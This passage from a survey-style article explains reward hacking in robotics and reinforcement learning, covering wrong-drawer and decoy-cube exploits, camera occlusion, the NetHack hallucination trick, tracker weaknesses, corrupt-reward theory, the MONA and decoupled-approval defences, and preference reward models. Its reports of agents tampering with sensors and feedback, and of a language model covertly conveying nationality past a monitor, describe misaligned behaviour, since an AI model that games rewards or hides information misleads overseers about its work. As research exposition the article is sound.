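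They then compared 22 models on 2,831 recordings whose grades a person had checked. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, 0.67 grades, but its error ranged from 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings to 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling towels. The models all date from 2025 or early 2026, so the ranking is out of date.

The researchers also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using grades from RoboReward 8B, grades from Google DeepMind's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, or a person's verdicts. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

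| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot clearly learned from RoboReward, though less than it did from a person. Lee and colleagues did not measure how much of this gap came from exploitation and how much from errors that only slowed learning.

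The researchers examined three mistakes by the Gemini model. In one recording, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box. The researchers suggest that the model fills in a typical course of events from partial evidence. Another recording showed the drawer opening, but the model gave 2 out of 5, and its description stopped before the pull. In the third, the model gave 5 although the robot was still holding the toy monkey above the towel, so a policy trained on such grades would earn no extra reward for letting go.

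*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, June 2026) describes a simulated robot that had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. A vision-language model judged whether the robot had succeeded, and its verdict was often yes before the robot had finished. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The task was learnable, since policies trained on the true reward peaked at success rates of roughly 60 to 80 percent in a separate comparison on this and three similar tasks. RoboReward, which was trained on recordings of real robots, produced no meaningful success on any of the four simulated tasks.

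Gumbsch and colleagues improved the judge by rewriting its instruction before training began. A second model saw some of the judge's mistakes on three expert demonstrations and proposed a new wording, which the researchers kept if it raised

(share of failures recognized) + 0.01 · (share of successes recognized)

The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognizing every success. In a task where the robot had to move a can, the judge given the original instruction accepted 26 percent of the clips in which the task was unfinished and all of those showing success. With the new instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips and 69 percent of the successful ones. Policies trained with the new instruction did much better despite the missed successes. For robots, this is more direct evidence than the game results that training with a strict judge can work better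 than training with a lenient one.

Some of the best instructions were factually wrong. One called a blue stick red, apparently because that matched how the model processed the image. When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction led to a success rate about 20 percent higher than the original after around 100 attempts, close to the result with a hand-programmed success test. The perfect record on unfinished clips deserves some caution because the researchers measured it on the same few demonstrations they used to choose the wording. Expert demonstrations also include moments when the task is unfinished, but not the mistakes of a policy that is still learning.

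### Learning to open the wrong drawer

In simulated tests, Lee and colleagues found that reward models with smaller errors produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But a rising success rate can hide the spread of other behavior, as it did in the drawer experiment. Luo and colleagues report that *Robometer* had already shown RoboReward giving high scores to robots that acted on the wrong object, and that these scores reinforced the mistake during training. Luo and colleagues found the same weakness in the Robometer reward model.

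In the drawer experiment, the instruction was "open the middle drawer", and an attempt succeeded if that drawer ended at least 54 millimeters open. A *wrong-object failure* is a failed attempt in which the upper drawer, which started partly open, opened more than 20 millimeters further. The simulator measured both distances but did not give them to the reward model.

The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that produces short sequences of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It had first learned from demonstrations. Each training run then consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and the researchers tested every final policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The control reward was the distance the middle drawer had opened, as a share of the required 54 millimeters. From a starting point of 17.2 percent success and 14.1 percent wrong-object failures, the rates changed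 by these percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five control runs. Three further runs with each reward gave similar results. Policies trained on Robometer and on true completion had moved about equally far from the starting policy, so stronger optimization does not explain the difference.

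The published recipe penalizes the robot for every time step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress to the reward, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In rollouts from a restricted version of the drawer task, 89 percent of wrong-object failures crossed this threshold, compared with 73 percent of successes. The failures also crossed it earlier, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 for successes, which reduced their total time penalty.

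As the reweighting rule predicts, both outcomes became more common, replacing attempts in which the robot achieved little. Of the starting policy's 512 attempts, 352 ended with neither drawer opened far enough to count, and most of these scored low. Pulling out the upper drawer looks much more like success than opening neither drawer.

Luo and colleagues traced this exchange in a second set of five runs, which began from a different policy, by comparing attempts from identical starting conditions before and after training. Of these other failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Meanwhile, 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. After training, the robot fumbled less and pulled a drawer more often, sometimes the wrong one, but there was no overall shift from the right drawer to the wrong one.

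The researchers traced the high scores to the way Robometer handles the instruction. They kept the recorded frames, changed only the instruction, and found that the score depends heavily on the type of task but hardly on which drawer is named. With "pick up the cup", the average score of the successful drawer attempts fell from 0.68 to 0.01. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75, and those that had opened the top one scored 0.60. RoboReward 8B made the same error, with average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one, even though its training data contained successful videos paired with altered instructions. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action performed on another object in the scene.

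### Stacking the wrong cube

In Luo and colleagues' second task, the right and wrong behaviors competed directly, whereas in the drawer task they had increased together. A simulated robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either almost the same red or clearly blue, lay nearby.

The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74 percent of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and after the researchers swapped the cubes, 78 percent did. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position. With the target in the first position, a correct stack scored 0.55 on average and a stack of the near-red decoy scored 0.67. The researchers therefore predicted, before training, that training with Robometer would lead the robot to stack the decoy.

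Wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts. Training on true success from the same starting point eliminated them. When the researchers put the target in the second position and the decoy in the first, Robometer favored the correct cube, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18 percent to zero, as predicted.

In a third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but the robot practiced with both decoys. Robometer distinguished the blue decoy from the target much better than it did the near-red one. The policy chose one position for both decoys, and the combined scores now favored the first position. Wrong-object stacks again fell to zero, even with the near-red decoy, which the robot had learned to stack when it practiced with only that one. In the two arrangements without exploitation, the robot succeeded in 88 and 84 percent of attempts. Whether a robot learns a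 good policy from the same reward model and task can thus depend on where two cubes lie and which examples it practices on.

Other reward models have different weak points. In the restricted version of the experiments, Luo and colleagues also tested LIV, which scores the similarity between the final image and the instruction. In all four stacking runs with LIV, the robot learned to stack the blue decoy, which it did not learn in any Robometer run. In one of the LIV runs, correct stacks fell from 20 to 6 out of 64 and stacks of the blue decoy rose from 21 to 46, while the average similarity rose only from −0.170 to −0.163. Across both tasks and both reward models, wrong-object failures increased in 11 of the 20 restricted runs.

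### Putting the other objects back

The robot gets its undeserved score by moving something the instruction does not mention. Luo and colleagues removed that source of reward without changing Robometer. After each attempt, they restored the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames, then returned every unnamed object to its starting position, leaving the robot and the named object in place. The simulator redrew the frames, and Robometer scored the new images. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers closed.

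On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost exactly as training on true completion did. In the stacking arrangement where training on Robometer's scores had led the robot to stack the decoy, the robot no longer stacked the wrong object, and its success rate rose from 19 to 82 percent.

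Simpler versions did not work. Re-rendering the scene without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the reset is necessary. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimeter reduced the drawer policy's success to 25 out of 512 attempts, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

A separate success classifier, trained on 384 drawer attempts with outcome labels from the simulator, also prevented the increase in wrong-object failures. When training started from the second policy, the classifier raised success by 15.8 points. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score did not help further, so in this case a small classifier with relevant labels made the general-purpose model unnecessary.

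To see whether the learned behavior would carry over to a physical robot, Luo and colleagues ran the drawer policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. The policies received no further training. Each row covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
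| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer with re-rendered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer training nearly tripled the rate of wrong-object failures. The gap between the Robometer and true-completion policies is 14 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25, so its direction is much more certain than its size. These trials show that an exploit learned in simulation carries over to physical robots. They don't show a robot learning the exploit from real images, although Robometer's scores suggest that one could. On videos of the starting policy's physical trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 and successes only 0.34.

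The evidence covers two simulated tasks, policies built for a single task each, and one to eight training runs per reward. Only the drawer task has physical trials. The repair needs a simulator that can restore past states and a list of the objects that the instruction names. A robot practicing in a real kitchen cannot put the other drawers back and photograph the same moment again, so designers would have to train it in simulation first. Resetting unnamed objects removes only the reward for moving them. It would not help when a judge accepts a nut before it is on the peg, because the nut is the object the robot is supposed to move.

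## Agents that mislead cameras, trackers and detectors

The drawer robot's camera correctly showed which drawer had opened, but the reward model misread the image. In sensor manipulation, the image no longer contains the information needed to judge the outcome, so a more accurate reward model may do no better.

### A claw that seemed to grasp

The best-known case comes from the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues on human preferences. In one task, a simulated claw had to grasp an object, and people compared clips of its attempts, all shown from a single viewpoint. According to Dharna and colleagues, the policy learned to hold the claw in the camera's line of sight, where it appeared to be grasping the object.

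The illusion follows from how a camera works. A point at sideways position x, height y and distance z from the lens appears in the image at

(f · x/z, f · y/z)

where f is the focal length. Doubling x, y and z together leaves the result unchanged, so all points on a straight line from the lens land on the same spot. A claw 60 centimeters from the lens can cover an object 90 centimeters away, although 30 centimeters of air separate them. A viewer has to judge the gap from other clues, such as shadows and apparent size, and a plain simulated scene may offer few of them.

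The error probably started with the people comparing the clips, not with the learned reward model or policy. If people mistook the hovering claw for a grasp, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded the hovering. Early in training, some rollouts would have brought the claw across the line of sight by chance, and people would have preferred those clips because they looked more like grasping than the rest.

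The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators estimate depth. The evaluators could then tell a hovering claw from a real grasp, and their choices could teach the reward model the difference. The method of learning from comparisons did not need to change. This is an anecdote, so it shows that a policy can learn this trick but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

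### The same illusion with an automatic judge

In a 2025 report for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford University, three students tested whether a vision-language judge has the same weakness. They had Google's open model Gemma 3 score images of a simulated robot arm that had to move its gripper to a red target. Before any training, they compared the scores with the true distances between gripper and target. When the two were equally far from the camera, the scores tracked their closeness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6. When one was behind the other along the camera's line of sight, the correlation was −0.2.

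The students then trained a policy on the scores and tested it with 100 random target positions. More than 80 percent of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. The gripper reached the target in 7 percent of attempts. In a second training run, half of the parallel simulations showed the judge a side view and half a front view, and the success rate rose to 41 percent. An error in depth in one view is a sideways error in the other, so a policy that has no information about which view the judge will see scores best by reaching the target.

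This evidence is modest. The report covers one robot task with few training runs, since each took about 35 hours, and it gives the first policy's success rate as 7 percent in one place and 0 in another. The corridor also has a simpler explanation than a learned trick. If the scores hardly depend on depth, training does little to correct errors in depth, and the policy's final positions will spread out along the line of sight even if no false position scores higher than the target. The claw's behavior depended on people preferring a false grasp to an undisguised failure, while the gripper's may have needed only scores that barely reflected depth.

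Some designers now plan for misleading camera views. *InSight* (2026) describes a robot system that acquires new skills and uses a judge that receives a side view and a view from the gripper. The judge's written instructions warn that objects seen from above look close even when a large vertical gap separates them. If the side view shows any gap, the judge must not count the movement as finished, even if the gripper view shows the gripper and the object overlapping.

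### Hallucinating the Oracle

A more elaborate case comes from NetHack, a dungeon game that draws its world with letters and symbols. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *MOTIF*, trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent's reward had two parts:

r = α₁ · r_message + α₂ · r_task

The first part of the reward, r_message, was learned from the short messages NetHack uses to describe events, such as "The door opens." The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play. A small network learned to predict the choices, and its output became r_message, with a deduction for messages the agent had already seen in the same game. The second part was a hand-coded reward of 50, which the NetHack Learning Environment, a software package for training agents on the game, gave when a character near the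 agent looked like the Oracle.

The trained agent completed the task in about 30 percent of games (40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues), although no earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. While the agent hallucinated, the game drew monsters as randomly chosen creatures from elsewhere in the dungeon. The agent normally attacked monsters, but it now stayed near one without fighting. If it survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually appeared as the Oracle, and the task counted as complete.

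This closely fits the definition of sensor manipulation. The agent changed which symbols the screen showed for the creatures in the dungeon, and the success check relied on those symbols, so the agent passed it without bringing the Oracle any nearer. The hallucination also spoiled the agent's own view, which is normally a reason not to tamper with a shared sensor. Here the false Oracle completed the task at once, so the agent no longer needed an accurate view.

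The hand-coded reward failed because it did not check the creature's real identity. Motif is therefore weak evidence about errors in learned reward models, though people often cite it as a story about AI feedback. The learned reward encouraged the fighting and survival skills the agent needed to live long enough to find and kill the mold, and an agent trained on the task reward alone did not discover the trick. Klissarov and colleagues use the term *misalignment by composition* for cases like this, where two rewards that lead to acceptable behavior separately lead to unwanted behavior together.

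Small changes to the setup also affected the outcome. When the researchers reworded Llama 2's instructions without really changing their meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. In another version, success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, and the agent still performed well, though it succeeded less often. This fix requires knowing when the sensor is unreliable. NetHack displays a notice on the screen while the player hallucinates, but there is no such notice for a blocked camera unless the designers build one.

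### How a tracker can reward a motionless cup

Suppose the cup robot gets more reward the closer the tracked cup is to the tray, and the cup is 30 centimeters away. The robot has several ways to raise its reward without bringing the cup to the tray.

The simplest way to mislead a tracker is *occlusion*, or blocking the view of the object. The tracker still has to output a position, and some trackers assume that a hidden object keeps moving as it did before. The robot pushes the cup 2 centimeters toward the tray within one frame, then covers it with its hand. The cup stops, but the estimated position advances another 2 centimeters per frame and reaches the tray 14 frames later. Other trackers keep the last position they recorded, which is safer in this case but lets the robot hide a failure. If the hand covers the cup just before knocking it off the table, the reward doesn't change because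 the tracker still reports the cup's old position.

An *identity switch* requires a second object. Suppose a similar cup already stands on the tray. The tracker identifies each cup by comparing appearance and position from frame to frame. When the robot's arm sweeps across both cups, the tracker briefly loses them and may attach the first cup's label to the second when they reappear. If it does, the reward jumps to its maximum in one step.

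*Drift* is the error that can build up when a tracker matches each frame to the one before. An error of 1 millimeter per frame adds up to 30 centimeters in 300 frames. Drift becomes easier to exploit when the tracked points slide off the cup and onto the gripper touching it, because the robot can then earn the reward by holding its empty gripper over the tray. A reward like that of Guzey and colleagues, which compares how far the tracked points move with how far they moved in a human video, could have the same weakness. Points that had slipped onto a moving finger might still travel the right distance.

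The last failure is *jitter*, the small random wobble in a tracker's output when nothing moves. It does little harm if the reward depends on the current position, because the errors mostly average out. It matters when the reward adds up movement, as it might for a robot that has to shake a bottle. If the tracker's error in each of the two image directions is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent from frame to frame, the apparent movement between two frames averages

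σ√π ≈ 1.77σ

With tracking noise of σ = 1 millimeter at 30 frames per second, a motionless bottle appears to travel 53 millimeters every second. The robot can increase this false movement by holding the bottle wherever the tracker works worst, perhaps in shadow. Measuring the distance from the starting position instead of the total path would stop the errors from adding up.

Robotics papers describe precautions against such failures. *AnyGrasp* (2022), which presents a system for finding good grasps, uses an overhead camera for objects at rest but a camera on the robot's wrist for moving ones, because the robot might block the overhead view during tracking. Two of the depth cameras considered for the wrist give no depth reading for objects closer than 15 centimeters, so the researchers chose a third model. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), about robots that copy tasks from human videos, allows only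 one object of each kind in the scene. It also lets an operator lock a label so that it cannot move to another object.

These precautions show that tracker failures happen in practice, but neither paper describes a policy that learned to cause one. The evidence for learned tracker exploits is therefore indirect. It consists of the known failures, the general reasons why training reinforces undeserved reward, and the resemblance to the claw. Of the four failures, occlusion seems the easiest to learn. A robot that handles objects often covers them with its own hand, so even an untrained policy would produce many examples. An identity switch requires a lookalike in the right place, and slow drift gives the policy little information about which movements caused it.

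### The delusion box and the bucket

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied agents that can control their own input, using the example of a "delusion box", an imagined device between the world and the agent that replaces what the agent observes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports that they showed any reinforcement-learning agent is vulnerable to this problem. The basic reason is that if the reward depends only on observations and the box can produce any observation, it can produce the ones with the highest reward. Real work can't earn more, and it usually takes time and sometimes fails. The argument concerns agents that maximize reward successfully, so it doesn't establish whether an agent in a particular training run will find the box.

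Leike and colleagues built a small test of the same idea. An agent moves around a grid and waters tomato plants by stepping on their squares. Each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. One square contains a bucket, and an agent standing there has the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered.

The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms earned high reward but did badly on the hidden measure, the number of plants actually watered, because the agents chose the bucket. This is to be expected, since the researchers put the bucket within easy reach and the reward did not penalize using it. The grid contains no learned sensor or camera, so the experiment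 confirms the incentive but does not show how hard it would be to discover a comparable trick in a kitchen.

Leike and colleagues point out that the bucket square might have contained the switch for a sprinkler that really watered all the plants at once. An agent that sees only the resulting observations cannot tell such a sprinkler from a bucket that just makes the plants look watered.

### The corrupt reward channel

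Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. Each state s has a true reward v(s) between 0 and 1. The agent receives

r(s) = C_s(v(s))

where C_s is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In a state where the sensor works, C_s changes nothing. Their example of a faulty state is a house robot that stands in the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and receives the maximum from then on. C_s then turns every true reward into 1.

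Suppose the agent knows nothing about the true rewards or how they are corrupted, so every combination is possible. For every world with true reward v(s) and observed reward r(s), there is a second world with true reward 1 − v(s) and a corruption function that gives the agent the same r(s). The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, and therefore to t over t steps.

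Now take the world in which the choice of policy matters most. Call the true reward of its best policy M and that of its worst policy m. In the mirror world, the worst policy becomes the best and earns t − m. An agent that earns G in the first world earns t − G in the mirror world. It therefore falls short of the best policy by M − G in the first and by

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

in the second. The two shortfalls add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Since M − m is the largest shortfall that any policy can suffer, no learning method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than half of the worst possible one. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes is no safer in this sense, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

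That result depends mostly on the assumption that anything is possible. Cameras usually work, and designers know a good deal about how they fail. Everitt and colleagues therefore tried a milder setting in which some states are certainly free of corruption, at most q of the others are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and states with high reward are common. Even so, they constructed cases in which ordinary reinforcement learning does almost as badly as possible. If 100 states might be corrupt and only two actually are, it can still lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step.

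They found the same result for an agent that tries to maximize true reward and treats r only as evidence about it. Such an agent explores, decides which state is probably best, and stays there. If that state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes will correct the mistake, because it learns about a state's reward only while in that state, where the evidence is corrupt.

The positive result removes this restriction by letting the agent receive information about a state while it is somewhere else, for example from a person who evaluates situations the agent is not in. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it receives reports about that state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. At most q states can be corrupt, so in the second case most of the reports are true. If at most one state can be corrupt,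 three reports are enough.

The guarantee depends on the source of the error. It applies to a sensor that gives false readings in certain places, because the fault does not affect reports received elsewhere. It does not help if all the reports share a mistake, as they would if one biased reward model produced them. Sending a person a recording to evaluate later also does not help if the robot's hand was blocking the camera when the recording was made.

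### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into a practical training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. An overseer gives a proposed action a score, called approval, that takes its long-term consequences into account. At each step, the policy randomly samples two actions independently. The robot carries out one, and the overseer scores the other. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely according to its score, and gives no credit to the action the robot carried out.

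Suppose the cup robot can either move the cup, which deserves an approval score of 1, or interfere with the feedback, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that moment. The policy initially chooses each action half the time. In ordinary training, moving the cup scores 1 and interfering scores 10, so the policy learns to interfere more often. With decoupled approval, the robot interferes during half of all queries, whichever action the query is about. This adds an average of 5 to the score for each action, so moving the cup scores 6 and interfering scores 5, and training favors moving the cup.

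In general, write k for the action in the query, δ(k) for the deserved approval and c for the false bonus. Training changes the policy π in the direction

(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)

where ∇ log π(k) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. Because c depends on the action taken and not on k, its average contribution is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k). The second average is always zero, since making some actions more likely must make others less likely. The bonus therefore cancels out on average, though in any single update it still adds noise.

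The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent collects apples. The feedback passes through physical objects: the distance between two blocks represents the score, and the agent can push the blocks or throw them. They counted an episode as tampering if the score that arrived ever differed from the original by more than 10. The approval rows below use the same type of learning algorithm:

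| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The secure-channel agent's 6 percent in the last row is probably accidental, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks. Decoupled approval matched that rate. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling lowered tampering from 26 to 12 percent, still twice the secure-channel agent's rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from rewarding each action by its approval alone and ignoring later rewards, rather than from decoupling. Agents trained this way threw the blocks only when they came across them on the way to the apples, and decoupling largely removed the incentive to do even that.

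The method requires a good deal of oversight. The approval scores in these experiments came from a network that the researchers had trained with access to the true reward, so they were about as good as they could be. A person would have to judge whether a proposed movement is wise before seeing the result. The learned modules in robotics mostly judge an action after the robot has taken it. A success classifier, for example, needs an image of what happened, so it can't score an action that is only proposed.

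The cancellation also fails when the false bonus depends on the query. If the robot's interference changes approval only for questions about interfering, the bonus no longer cancels. If it replaces every score with the same number, the scores carry no information while the interference lasts. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption fall outside their assumption. The method also only removes an incentive to interfere, so an agent that would block the camera by habit, or as a side effect of useful work, has no particular reason to stop.

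### Removing the payoff for a blocked camera

Many ways of misleading a sensor take several steps, and the first ones earn nothing. The agent has to move an object in front of the camera before it can profit from the blocked view. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim at this gap between preparation and payoff. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the policy learns to choose the action with the highest value of

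(immediate reward) + (overseer's approval)

and rewards from later steps have no influence on the choice. The agent can still act sensibly over long periods, because the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects an action to be. The foresight comes from the overseer instead of from the rewards that eventually arrive.

The Camera Dropbox experiment uses a grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push only one box into the hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push the other into the hole without ending the episode, then push in the first one too. This earns more reward than pushing in one box as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

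Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for the second box back to the move that blocked the camera. With MONA, the reward for that move has to come from an overseer's approval. An overseer who wants a single box in the hole sees little use in pushing it toward the camera and gives the move a low score. The method's main attraction is that the overseer does not have to realize that the box will block the view. MONA can therefore work against tricks that nobody has anticipated, provided their early steps do not look useful.

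The researchers first gave the agent perfect approval scores, computed from a policy that did the task as intended. An agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without blocking the camera if it looked some intermediate number of steps ahead. In practice, designers would have to find that number without a reliable measure of success, because they could not trust the camera.

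The grid is small enough for the researchers to compute the best behavior directly, so the experiment compares the behaviors that the two objectives favor but does not measure how often a robot would find the exploit by chance. The simulated camera is a fixed rule that decides when the episode ends, not a learned sensor.

MONA limits performance because the overseer will not approve even an excellent strategy if they cannot see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn to play it. A robot might likewise miss an odd but effective way of getting a cup onto a tray.

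The method relies on a delay between tampering and its reward, so it offers no protection when one movement of the arm both covers the lens and earns a high score. The apple-collecting agents that learned from approval of their own actions had a similarly short-sighted objective and still tampered in 18 percent of episodes, when the blocks were within reach. Decoupling addresses this single-step tampering, so the two methods complement each other. Designers can also choose how much behavior counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

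MONA's protection also disappears if the approval depends on what happens afterward. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality in its wording, because nationality helped predict the right answer in the artificial data. MONA prevented this when a monitor scored the rewritten text. But when a fixed second model made the decision and the result was used as approval, the first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For the same reason, using a success classifier's score at the end of a rollout as approval for a robot's earlier movements would again reward movements that set up a blocked view.

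Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate by watching the results. They do not recommend it for present systems and advise designers to try more monitoring first.

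## Reward models trained on human preferences

The reward for the claw that seemed to grasp an object was based on people's comparisons of short clips. Chatbot developers collect judgments in much the same way. They show a person two answers to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and train a reward model to predict such choices. These systems produce text, so they don't use a camera or a learned sensor. Their errors come from the people, the reward model, and the assumptions that connect the two.

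### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons, a reward model r needs a rule that turns its scores for two outputs into a prediction. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical formula for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts r to minimize the loss

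L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over N comparisons. If the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, that comparison adds 0.13 to the sum. If it scores 2 points less, it adds 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive. For clips of behavior, r(A) is the total reward over the clip. For chatbots it is usually one score for the whole answer.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score of zero has no particular meaning, and scores have no maximum, unlike success probabilities. The comparisons also record which answer won but not why. If cheerful answers win slightly more often than others, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding cheerfulness.

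A reward model can favor very odd features in the outputs it scores. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in April 2026. One of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable outputs that didn't. Models trained with that reward model learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then trained new models on their outputs, which strengthened the tendency.

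The trained reward model scores answers that the policy, here a language model, writes in response to many prompts. Training on these scores usually includes a KL penalty, so in the idealized case it reweights the answers by exp(r/β), as it did with the cup robot's rollouts. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

### Atari agents and frozen reward models

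In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents on learned rewards while people continued to compare new clips. As a harsher test, they also froze some of the finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch, so nobody could correct the model when an agent found a weakness.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder and get a key to complete the level. An agent trained on the frozen reward model climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, a detective has to catch a suspect hiding behind a window. The agent walked left and right below the window, occasionally jumping toward the suspect and missing. Both agents collected plenty of learned reward for behavior that earned nothing in the game. New comparisons during training can expose this, because people see the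 agent standing on the ladder and start to prefer other clips.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, offer an explanation for the reward models' errors in which more training examples would not have helped. The Bradley-Terry loss for clips assumes that people compare only the reward earned within each clip, but people also think about what will happen next. A clip that ends at the top of the ladder looks better than one that ends at the bottom because the key is closer, even if neither clip contains any points.

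In reinforcement learning, the *value* V of a state is the reward an agent can expect from that state onward. Suppose two clips begin in the same state and last a single step, one ending in state x and the other in state y. If people judge the clips by what is likely to follow, they choose the first with probability

σ(V(x) − V(y))

The reward model assumes that this probability is

σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y))

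where r̂ is the learned reward. The loss is lowest when the two agree, which happens when r̂ equals V plus a constant. With unlimited data, the reward model would predict every choice as well as possible, yet it would pay the agent for being in promising situations, as though they were the goal. Longer clips lead to a mixture of reward and value.

Designers often reward progress to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show when this goes wrong. The agent waits in a common state that gives no reward. From there it reaches an intermediate state that gives a reward of −1 per step, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and returns the agent to the common state.

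Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. An agent that always moves on receives about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the intermediate state. Moving on then yields about 1.03 per step in learned reward, while staying in the intermediate state yields 5. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however slight, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

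The danger is greatest when the agent can't return to the goal often but can remain near it indefinitely. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, completing the level ended the game, while the top rung remained available. The cup robot would face the same problem if people preferred clips of a cup held over the tray to clips of a cup on the table, and if each rollout ended as soon as the cup touched the tray. Holding the cup over the tray would then earn the robot reward until time ran out.

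The explanation doesn't cover the missed jumps in Private Eye. Marklund and colleagues treat these as a separate error, in which the reward model probably gave credit for almost catching the suspect. They also reinterpret the old results without training new Atari agents, so nobody has shown that a loss that separates reward from value would have brought the agent down from the ladder. They say their mathematical definition, in which the learned reward is an exact mixture of reward and value, is probably too strict for real systems.

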